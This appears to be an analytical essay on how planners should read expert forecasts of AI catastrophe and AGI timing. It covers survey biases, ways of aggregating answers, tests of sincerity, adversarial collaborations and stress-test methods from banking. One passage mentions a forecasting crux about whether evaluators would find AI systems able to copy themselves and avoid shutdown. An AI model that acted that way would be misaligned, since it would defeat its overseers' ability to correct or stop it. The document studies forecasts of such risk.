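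These averages do not show whether a few experts were almost certain of Level 10 or most gave it a small chance. Individual changes of mind can also cancel out in an average. Among experts who had answered the same question in summer 2025, the expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. A planner would learn more from interviewing these people than from the average rise of 0.2.

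The scale measures the size of an impact, not whether it is good, so level 10 is also not a forecast of catastrophe. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. LEAP covers harms separately, for example through the forecasts of cybercrime under slow and rapid AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

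The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They also estimated when this would happen if it does. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80%. The median expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's median date was 2047.

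The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it does not mean that "experts expect AGI by 2050". An expert who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. The chance would rise to 40% by 2050 and reach 50% only in about 2057. Someone who expects the panel to be slow to recognise AGI should give an even later date.

The range from 2039 to 2065 describes the typical expert's uncertainty, not how much the experts disagree with each other. One expert who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 would barely change it. That view may be unusual on the panel, but Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. These leaders may know more than the panel, but they also have a greater commercial interest in AI.

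### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 with 272 experts from around the world. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts gave a probability to each of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario and for one in which organisations and governments adopt pragmatic safeguards.

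With business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With safeguards, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were still above 5%.

These numbers are less extreme than they look, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. The 5% is not a probability of mass death, since one expert may have imagined a pandemic and another a market crash. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

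The figures are also means, so a risk could average above 5% if 23 experts said 50% and the other 249 said 1%. The study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty in the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed.

Nor can the planner simply combine the 24 risks. If they were independent, with five at 10% and nineteen at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

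1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.95¹⁹ = 78%

That assumes safeguards are in place. But the risks overlap, since an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all 24 answers described the same few events, the total could be little more than 10%. It would have been useful to ask each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and to see whether they accepted what their separate answers implied.

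The panel was not a random sample either. Many of the experts co-authored the paper, although they answered anonymously. People who agree to three rounds of questions about AI risk probably take the subject more seriously than those who decline.

### Who is missing

Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers and 150 reply, of whom 30, or 20%, think that an AI catastrophe is more likely than not. If people with that view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, only about 8% of the 1,000 would hold it, and if they were a third as likely, about 43% would. It is impossible to tell from the replies alone which figure is closer to the truth.

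Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by comparing response rates across different groups of researchers. This check can use only what the organisers know about everyone invited, and they don't know the opinions of people who never replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the survey for leaving out AI ethics conferences, whose participants may be more concerned with present harms. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns instead that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both criticisms could be right, because someone who expects rapid progress may also fear it.

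Recruiting through networks or events can produce a sample in which a tail view is typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Part of the gap may come from changes to the question and the two years between the surveys, but people who attend a talk on existential risk are also likely to be worried about it.

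Respondents to a forecasting survey described by Epoch AI, a research organisation, leaned the same way. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and half expected that level of AI by 2030. Epoch AI roughly characterises the respondents as junior AI professionals with views that are fairly common in the AI safety community. A planner who recruited only from that community would find few outliers on the worried side, because such worry would be ordinary there.

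Who counts as an "expert" also matters. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* According to *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (The Right Questions, 2026), a podcast episode on the survey, only 21% of the 111 participants had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

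Suppose the 21% who knew the argument gave catastrophe a 20% chance on average and everyone else gave it 4%. The group's mean would be 0.21 × 20% + 0.79 × 4%, or about 7%. An organiser who counted only people familiar with safety arguments as experts would report 20% from the same answers. This is defensible because someone who has never met a major argument can hardly have weighed it. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read the arguments, and researchers who build AI systems may learn things that the arguments leave out. The planner should report both figures.

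Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. In summer 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that only 9% thought AI's risks outnumbered its benefits. The survey also asked "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes from the answers that they mostly are not. This need not contradict the survey by Grace and colleagues. A researcher who would give extinction a 10% chance if asked may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening.

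Researchers can also favour drastic action without holding an extreme view of the risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance might support this because so much is at stake, while someone who gives it a 30% chance might oppose it because they expect less careful developers to take the lead. Planners therefore should not assume that everyone who supports a pause expects disaster.

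### Zeros and "never"

The most extreme answers are often the hardest to interpret. In a 2019 survey, some respondents used extreme entries to mean "never". Suppose eight of ten experts say that a milestone will arrive in 2045 and the other two enter the year 9999. The mean is 3636, which none of the experts believes. Deleting the two entries lowers the mean to 2045 but removes the only sceptics from the data. The median is 2045 with or without those two entries.

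LEAP's AGI question largely avoids this problem by asking how likely AGI is this century before asking for a date. An expert who thinks AGI is impossible can answer 0% to the first part and doesn't have to invent a year.

A probability of exactly zero is hard to interpret. In the XPT, seven participants gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. Some participants entered numbers near the bottom of that range, so the format did not force anyone to write zero. A zero may mean that the respondent thinks extinction is logically impossible, considers it too unlikely to bother with, or dislikes the question. Taken literally, it means that no evidence could change the respondent's mind, which few people would accept if an interviewer pointed it out.

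Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe. One says 60%, one says zero and the other eight say 2%. A planner could combine their answers with the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds, a method many forecasters favour. For the last method, the planner converts each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), so 60% becomes 1.5 and 2% becomes about 0.0204. The planner then multiplies the ten odds, takes the tenth root and converts the result back to a probability.

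| How the analyst treats the zero | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 7.6% | 2% | 0% |
| Replaces it with 1 in 10,000 | 7.6% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Replaces it with 1 in a million | 7.6% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Replaces it with 1 in a billion | 7.6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Leaves it out | 8.4% | 2% | 3.2% |

The mean depends heavily on the 60% expert. If that person had said 2% like most of the others, the mean would be 1.8%. The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on the zero, which makes the result zero whatever the other nine answers are, unless the analyst changes or removes it. The choice of replacement can change the result threefold. Neither outlier affects the median.

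The geometric mean of odds does not exist when a survey has both a 0% and a 100% answer, as the one by Grace and colleagues does, because the calculation multiplies zero by infinity. Anyone who reports one for such data has altered or removed some of the most extreme answers, and should say how.

### What a number leaves open

None of these averages can show whether the 60% expert knows something the others do not. The expert may have seen unpublished results, misread the question, or answered a different one, such as how likely a catastrophe is *if* developers build superhuman AI. In that last case, if the expert gives superhuman AI a 10% chance in the period and sees little danger without it, their answer to the original question would be about 6%.

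Experts in the Delphi study struggled with one of its 24 risks, which concerned harm to AI systems themselves. None of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covered harm to AI systems, and experts were told to adapt the section on human and civil rights. Several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a judgment about how much the risk mattered. Without these comments, Saeri and colleagues could have mistaken that uncertainty for an opinion about the risk. They left it out of their main chart.

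Interviews give experts more room than surveys to explain their views. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about whether AI systems could take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves, and it covers their reasoning as well as their conclusions. Twenty-five people are too few to show how common a view is, so a planner could use a large survey to find the outliers and then interview them. The survey organisers would need to be able to contact respondents again, which may make people with unpopular views less willing to state them.

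## Tests of sincerity: tournaments, debates and conduct

An interview can bring out an outlier's reasons. But before building a scenario on the expert's 60% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, the planner also needs some sign that the expert believes it. Experts can give answers they don't believe for several reasons, and a test that detects one may miss the others.

### How an answer can fail to be a belief

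Some experts exaggerate or play down a risk for the sake of a cause or a company. Others have nothing to promote but want to be helpful, so asking them for extreme views can produce such views. If the planner announces that the department is looking for overlooked dangers, one of these experts may supply one.

An answer can also express an attitude. David Gal and Derek Rucker give the example of a restaurant with terrible food and great service. A diner who is asked to rate only the service may call it terrible to show displeasure with the food. Similarly, an expert who is angry with AI companies may answer 60% to express that anger. Political scientists call this expressive responding.

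Some people joke or don't read the question. Others have no estimate until somebody asks for one, so they make up a number from whatever comes to mind. They are not lying, but they may give a different number a week later.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. An expert who privately gives an outcome a 60% chance may say 5% because colleagues would laugh at the higher figure. The planner has no reason to question such an ordinary answer.

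| Failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating for a cause or a company | Pay for accurate forecasts of early steps, and compare the answer with the expert's conduct | The view becomes milder when it costs something |
| Pleasing the interviewer | Tell half the panel that the planner suspects overlooked dangers, and the other half that the planner suspects exaggerated ones | The two halves give different probabilities |
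| Expressing an attitude | Ask about the attitude first | The probability is lower once the expert has had a chance to complain |
| Joking or carelessness | Include an absurd option | The respondent chooses it |
| Inventing a number | Ask again weeks later, and check that related answers fit together | The answers don't match |
| Hiding an extreme belief | Compare anonymous answers with named ones, or use a list experiment | More people hold the view when nobody can identify them |

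In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI will probably cause a catastrophe by 2030". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% of respondents hold the sensitive view, although no individual has admitted to it. The method needs many respondents. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 55 percentage points for a panel of fifty and 12 points for a survey of 1,000. A list experiment could reveal a view that many people in a profession secretly hold, but not one that only two or three hold. To learn about those rare views, the planner has to rely on a confidential conversation.

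### Paying for accuracy

Most of the evidence on expressive responding comes from American politics, where Democrats and Republicans give different answers even to factual questions. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues offered some respondents small payments for correct answers. The payments narrowed the gap between the parties, and the researchers called the part that disappeared "partisan cheerleading".

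Researchers have since tried to reduce such cheerleading with payments, requests for honesty and other methods. Across 44 American studies, the average gap between the parties fell from about 19% of the answer scale to 14%, a reduction of a quarter. Payments reduced the gap by about a third, requests for honesty had a smaller effect, and list experiments showed no cheerleading. These figures suggest that most of the disagreement was real.

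Payment may also narrow the gap by making people think harder and rely less on the first answer that suits their side. A narrower gap therefore does not prove that the unpaid respondents were lying.

Forecasts are closer to the planner's problem than facts are, since respondents cannot look up the answer. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked Americans to predict inflation over the next year, before the 2024 presidential election and again after the new president took office. Some received a fixed fee, while others could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their forecast was accurate. In the fixed-fee group, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% when their party lost the presidency, and Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%. It also brought forecasts closer to those of professionals,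 so some participants may have tried harder to find a sensible number.

Other studies have found much less insincerity. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested whether people sincerely believed the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. They asked respondents to be honest, ran a list experiment, gave people other ways to express related feelings, and let them bet on predictions that stemmed from the claim. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, although only about half were confident. In *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, Dolan (2025) reports evidence that partisan views of the economy after the 2024 election may also have been sincere.

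Familiarity may explain some of the difference. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, note that payments often reduce bias about published statistics and debunked headlines. When a claim is new to people, they may know nothing that contradicts the answer their side would like, so they give a biased answer sincerely. An AI catastrophe is similarly unfamiliar. An expert's allegiances could shape what they believe about it, and paying them for accuracy would not reveal a more moderate belief.

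These percentages do not carry over directly to a panel of experts, because the participants were mostly ordinary members of the public, and a $10 bonus is large for a survey but trivial to someone whose salary or life's work depends on AI. Expertise may not prevent cheerleading. Rholes and Wabitsch cite research that found a partisan gap in professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth, but not of inflation. The sizes are still a useful guide. If one expert says 20% and another says 0.12%, and a quarter of the difference is cheerleading by the first, that expert's real estimate is about 15%, still more than a hundred times the other's.

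### Absurd options

Sometimes researchers can be almost certain that an answer is insincere. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats picked Trump's, which was obviously smaller.

Williams, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Do you really believe that?*, invented a conspiracy theory for the same purpose. They asked 810 New Zealanders whether the Canadian military was secretly developing an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons. Williams (2026), *Conspiracy theories*, reports that 7.2% called this probably or definitely true. At the end of the survey, 8.3% admitted joking or otherwise answering insincerely. Together, the two tests flagged 13.3% of respondents, so only about 2% failed both. Since each test missed most of the people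 the other flagged, some insincere respondents probably escaped both.

These respondents greatly inflated the apparent support for rare beliefs. In the full sample, 6.5% (about 53 people) endorsed the theory that governments are covering up the spread of coronavirus by 5G phone networks. Without the flagged respondents, the figure was 2.7% (about 19 people). Nearly three-quarters of those who endorsed contradictory theories, such as that COVID-19 is a myth and that 5G spreads it, also showed signs of insincerity. Williams and colleagues acknowledge some uncertainty about whether their tests correctly identify insincere people.

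The share of mischievous respondents varies between surveys. *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands* flagged only 2.5% of respondents in a Dutch panel as mischievous, compared with 21% and 22% in earlier work on conspiracy beliefs. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the topic and partly to the panel's volunteers, who took the survey seriously. The philosophical article *Too humble for words* rejects the popular idea that every survey has the same share of trolls, because trolling depends on who answers and what the researchers ask.

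Even a low rate of careless or joking answers matters when the view of interest is rare. Suppose 1% of 1,000 AI researchers sincerely believe that catastrophe is almost certain, and another 2.5% answer carelessly or as a joke. If 40% of the second group choose the top of the scale, twenty people give that answer, but only ten are sincere. If the second group is 13.3% of the sample, 63 people give that answer, including the same ten. The planner should be more suspicious of extreme answers in a large anonymous survey than in an interview, where experts would have to keep up a joke for an hour. Using an absurd question to test sincerity in an interview would probably only annoy the experts.

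### Four months of paid persuasion

The XPT exposed extreme views to challenge from people who did not share them. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the organisers paid the winners. Even so, views barely moved. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from about twelve times. Karger puts little weight on the change, which may have been due as much to that year's news as to the arguments.

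The arguments varied in quality. In some exchanges, an expert cited Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that these were only one philosopher's opinion. In others, someone pointed out a fact their opponent had overlooked, and the opponent changed their forecast. A planner could read such exchanges to see which outliers respond to a good objection.

In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts would be. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon show them to be wrong. On this reading, the worried participants were sincere, but their long-term beliefs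 had become less accurate because the outcomes were so far off.

Alternatively, the belief may really concern only the long run. Karger told 80,000 Hours that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. Suppose two forecasters put this year's risk of catastrophe at 0.001%. One expects it to stay there, and the other expects it to double every three years. Over the next eight years, their total probabilities are 0.008% and 0.02%, both negligible. Over 38 years, they are 0.04% and about 22%. The second forecaster would look moderate on every short-range question and extreme on the long-range one, without any bias or pretence.

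The overestimates of other people's forecasts are slight evidence against deliberate exaggeration. Someone who had inflated their own number for effect would have no obvious reason to expect equally high numbers from everyone else. People who sincerely hold a view often assume that others share it, a tendency that the Bayesian truth serum requires.

A planner can try to separate the two readings by asking the expert when their forecasts should start to differ visibly from the consensus, and in what respect. The forecaster with the doubling risk should be able to name a year and a measurable sign. If the expert keeps postponing the date as it approaches, the researchers' explanation becomes more convincing.

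### An adversarial collaboration

One explanation for the deadlock was that the XPT covered too many subjects for anyone to examine AI properly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to concentrate on this one disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

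The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, and its absence by 2030 would reassure the worried group. Yet one of the top cruxes was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point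 gap. The institute tested cruxes one at a time, so several surprises in the same direction might close more of it.

The planner can also use cruxes to catch invented numbers, because an expert's answers must be consistent. Suppose an expert gives catastrophe a 20% chance and METR's finding a 30% chance, and says that the finding would raise the forecast to 50% but its absence would leave it at 20%. These answers imply a current forecast of 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20%, or 29%. To keep the 20%, the expert must accept that the absence of the finding would lower the forecast to about 7%. Someone whose forecast can rise but never fall either has not thought it through or does not intend to let evidence change it. The worried group passed a simple version of this test by naming a result that would reassure them.

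The answers changed a good deal when the question described a different outcome. The institute had defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When it asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics' figure rose eightfold, and the ratio between the groups fell from about 170 to 32. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Answers that vary with the severity of the outcome look more like beliefs than slogans. They also suggest that the groups disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about how soon a disaster would happen and how complete it would be. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping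 the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

The institute traces part of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the institute's summary objected that this reflects a general outlook only if the group gives such arguments the same weight on other subjects. If it does so only for AI, it may be special pleading. A planner can check by giving the expert an equally long argument on an unrelated topic, preferably one with a conclusion the expert dislikes.

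For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Peers' opinions are evidence, but people also face social pressure not to leave their side. A planner might therefore ask outliers what they would say if their closest colleagues disagreed with them.

### Public warnings and the marketing charge

By autumn 2026, some AI researchers were also making extreme statements about the near future. After the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would match the employees of AI laboratories in 2027, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of severe disruption from misaligned AI within a year at perhaps 20%. Severe disruption meant that people could no longer live normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of wider damage such as a major war. Earlier in the year, Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, had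 written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of this within a decade at over 10%. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes both. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a news report, attributes similar warnings to people in the AI industry.

Critics suspect that apocalyptic AI scenarios are a sales pitch. The technology writer Paris Marx has described them as a science-fiction storyline that exaggerates what AI companies' products can do and distracts from their more ordinary harms. The suspicion is reasonable, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable.

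But the charge explains some warnings better than others. It does not fit the protest group Stop AI. Wennerberg reports that some of its members have been arrested after chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. It also does not explain why so many respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance, since they get no publicity for their answers. The motive is unclear even for company employees, because a warning that attracts investors can also attract regulators and lawsuits.

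A warning can also be sincere and still benefit a company. An employer that gains from talk of powerful AI may hire people who believe in it and give them a platform. The planner should then worry less about whether these employees are sincere than about which of their colleagues the public doesn't hear from.

Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere but thinks they struggle to convince people partly because of their manner. Most people who expected an apocalypse would be frantic, whereas safety researchers write long, carefully qualified posts. Wennerberg also suspects that some of them secretly enjoy the drama. But tone is a poor test of sincerity, because a trained researcher may stay calm about a real fear and a campaigner can easily act frightened. The timing of a forecast is better evidence. If distant deadlines encourage extreme forecasts, as the XPT researchers suggest,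 a forecast for next year exposes its author to more embarrassment. That risk is limited, however, because a 20% forecast could still be sound if the event did not happen.

### Conduct

People's actions can reveal what they conceal in surveys. After voting by mail became a partisan issue in 2020, researchers compared Floridians' survey answers with official records. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail claimed they usually voted in person. Planners have no official record of an expert's beliefs about AI, but they can look at the expert's job, money and public commitments.

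Resignations are the most visible example. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let former employees keep theirs. Suppose that half of the employees who voice extreme fears are sincere, and that 10% of the sincere ones but only 1% of the others would make such a sacrifice. By Bayes' rule, an employee in this group who makes it is about 91% likely to be sincere.

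Staying in the job is much weaker evidence than leaving it. On the same assumptions, 90% of the sincere employees and 99% of the others stay, so the chance that an employee who stays is sincere falls only from 50% to 48%. Wennerberg finds it peculiar to respond to a possible apocalypse by leading safety work at a major AI company. But a person who thinks the company will build dangerous systems anyway may believe they can do the most good from inside, though that reasoning is also convenient for someone with a large salary.

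Personal finances are a weak test for a similar reason. A 10% chance of the world ending within a decade implies a risk of about 1% a year. For someone who believes this, $100 of savings would have to grow by about one extra dollar in the first year to make up for the risk, which is too little to justify stopping pension contributions. If the chance were 20% within a single year, the extra growth would have to be $25, and one would expect the person to behave noticeably differently.

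A bet seems more exact, but whoever bets on the end of the world cannot collect. One solution is to pay the worried person in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. With an interest rate of r after inflation, Yudkowsky breaks even if his probability of doom is

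1 − 100 × (1 + r)¹³ / 200

At an interest rate of zero, this is 50%. At 2% it is 35%, and at 5% it is only 6%, because the bet is then little more than an ordinary loan. The sum is also so small that publicity alone could justify the bet. To learn anything precise from such a bet, the planner would need to know the person's borrowing costs, and the person would need to stake an amount they would miss.

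Actions generally show that a belief is strong enough to act on, not how strong it is. An activist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% might go to jail to stop AI as readily as one who puts it at 60%. People also act on loyalties and moral convictions, so someone who thinks AI companies are behaving unjustly could protest without expecting a catastrophe. Sacrifices can also bring rewards, such as the admiration of other activists.

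Even a sacrifice that proves an expert is sincere is only weak evidence that the expert is right. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller abandoned their crops because they expected Christ to return that October. People make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs as readily as for correct ones. Suppose experts who sincerely claim a high risk of catastrophe are right 20% of the time, and those who claim it insincerely are right 5% of the time. If the planner thinks an expert is equally likely to be sincere or not, the claim has a 12.5% chance of being right. If the expert then makes a sacrifice, such as resigning, that raises the chance of sincerity to 91%, the claim's chance of being right rises to about 19%, and it would reach only 20% if the planner were certain the expert was sincere.

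## From extreme views to a scenario: selection and plausibility

A planner who searches a panel for its most extreme answer is also searching for its largest error. Suppose all fifty experts privately give a catastrophe a 1% chance, but none of them can turn that feeling into an exact number. Each report contains a random error in the odds with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the answers fall between 0.3% and 3%. The largest of fifty such errors is typically about 2.25 standard deviations. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, so the highest reported odds will be roughly

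(1/99) × 10^(0.5 × 2.25) = 0.135

This is a probability of about 12%, twelve times what anyone on the panel believes. Asking more people makes the problem worse. If 500 experts all believed 1%, the highest report would typically be about 25%.

On a real panel, experts' beliefs also differ. If beliefs vary as much as the errors do, the highest of fifty reports will be about 28%. On average, half of that report's distance from the centre of the panel, measured in log odds, comes from error, so the best guess at what this expert believes is about 6%.

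The planner can easily protect against this by asking the outlier again some weeks later and using the second answer. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the selection doesn't inflate the second one. This doesn't work if the expert remembers and repeats the first answer, and it doesn't remove mistakes in the belief itself. The two experts who expect AI to do 99% of a laboratory's research by 2030 may both have accepted the same faulty theory, in which case they would give the same answer every time.

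### Four ways to choose

The planner can turn the fifty answers about the laboratory into a scenario in several ways.

| Selection rule | Resulting scenario | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most extreme answer | 99%, or 3% | Most exposed to error |
| Take a high quantile of the pooled forecasts | More than 90% | Gives a number but no explanation |
| Take one representative of each cluster | 3%, about 50% and 99% | A single careless answer can form a cluster |
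| Take the outlier whose reasons survive questioning | 99%, with a route to it | Favours good storytellers |

The quantile rule needs a whole distribution from each expert. Suppose each of the 47 conventional experts gives a 5% chance that the share will pass 90%, the two high outliers give 95%, and the low outlier gives zero. The average is (47 × 5% + 2 × 95%) / 50, or 8.5%. Because this is more than 5%, the 95th percentile of the pooled forecast lies above 90%. More than half of the 8.5% comes from the conventional experts, so the planner can defend a scenario above 90% without claiming that the outliers are right. The planner couldn't do this with only the fifty experts' best guesses.

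Choosing one expert from each cluster, as some Delphi studies do, preserves variety. But it gives clusters of one, 47 and two experts the same space, and readers may assume that the three scenarios are equally likely.

Questioning the outliers is the only one of these methods that produces an explanation. It works best with the quantile rule, which can set the scenario's severity while the outlier explains how the world might get there. The questioners should include somebody who disagrees with the outlier, and should write down beforehand which facts would refute the argument. Otherwise they are likely to favor the expert with the most detailed story.

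### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Suppose one of the outliers describes five steps that lead to 99%, and gives each step a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Every step is more likely than not, but the chance of all five happening is only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the same expert gives the outcome a 60% chance, the other 43 percentage points must come from different routes. A stress test of this story alone would cover little more than a quarter of the expert's 60%, so the planner should ask for the other routes too.

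People rarely do this multiplication on their own. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe. In later experiments, people made this mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, less often when asked how many cases out of 100 would fit each description.

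Multiplying steps can also mislead in the opposite direction. A sceptic can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing the path to it into ten steps and giving each a 70% chance, which leaves less than 3%. That estimate is too low if the sceptic ignores other paths or forgets that success in the early steps would make the later ones more likely.

Detail is still useful in a stress test, because each step is a point where the plan could work or fail. As with a premortem, the planner should collect the probabilities before anyone reads the story.

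### How finance measures "severe but plausible"

Bank supervisors also need scenarios that are "severe but plausible", meaning bad enough to be a real test and credible enough for people to take seriously. In the European Banking Authority's (EBA's) stress tests, banks across the European Union (EU) calculate how much capital they would lose in an imaginary three-year downturn. Economists have developed several ways to measure how severe and plausible such a downturn is.

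*A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Central Bank (ECB), first scores each variable against its history. A score of 0 is the average of past mild episodes, and 100 is the worst episode on record. For example, if growth averaged −1% in mild recessions and fell to −5% in the worst one, a scenario with growth of −4% scores 75.

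Their second measure uses a statistical model of how eight variables, such as output, unemployment and house prices, move together. The model treats the economy as subject to random shocks, and the economists calculate how far they would have to shift the distribution of those shocks to produce the scenario. They express the result as the bias of a coin. A score of 0.5 is a fair coin and means no shift at all, while a score close to 1 means a very large one. In the simplest case, where the average of each shock i moves by δᵢ standard deviations and there are n shocks, the score q satisfies

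4q(1 − q) = exp(−Σδᵢ² / n)

Eight variables over twelve quarters make 96 shocks. A single shock of ten standard deviations gives a score of about 0.9, and so do 96 shocks that are each about one standard deviation worse than expected. The score therefore does not show whether a scenario contains one extreme shock or many moderate ones. The EBA's 2023 scenario scored about 0.93 and its 2025 scenario about 0.90. Figueres and colleagues regard 0.8 as a sensible minimum for a scenario meant to be severe but plausible.

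A third measure, growth-at-risk, uses present conditions, especially stress in financial markets, to estimate the whole range of possible future economic growth. By this measure, the 2025 scenario was the more severe of the two because it assumed a deep recession even though financial risk was low at the start. Even with good data, the choice of measure can change which scenario counts as more extreme.

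Growth-at-risk also gives each scenario an approximate probability. *How severe are European regulatory stress test scenarios?* (Dallari and Gattini, 2026) compares the EBA's scenarios of the past decade with the 10th percentile of such a model, the level that growth should fall below one time in ten. All the scenarios except those of 2021 and 2023 were harsher than that, but the model ruled none of them out.

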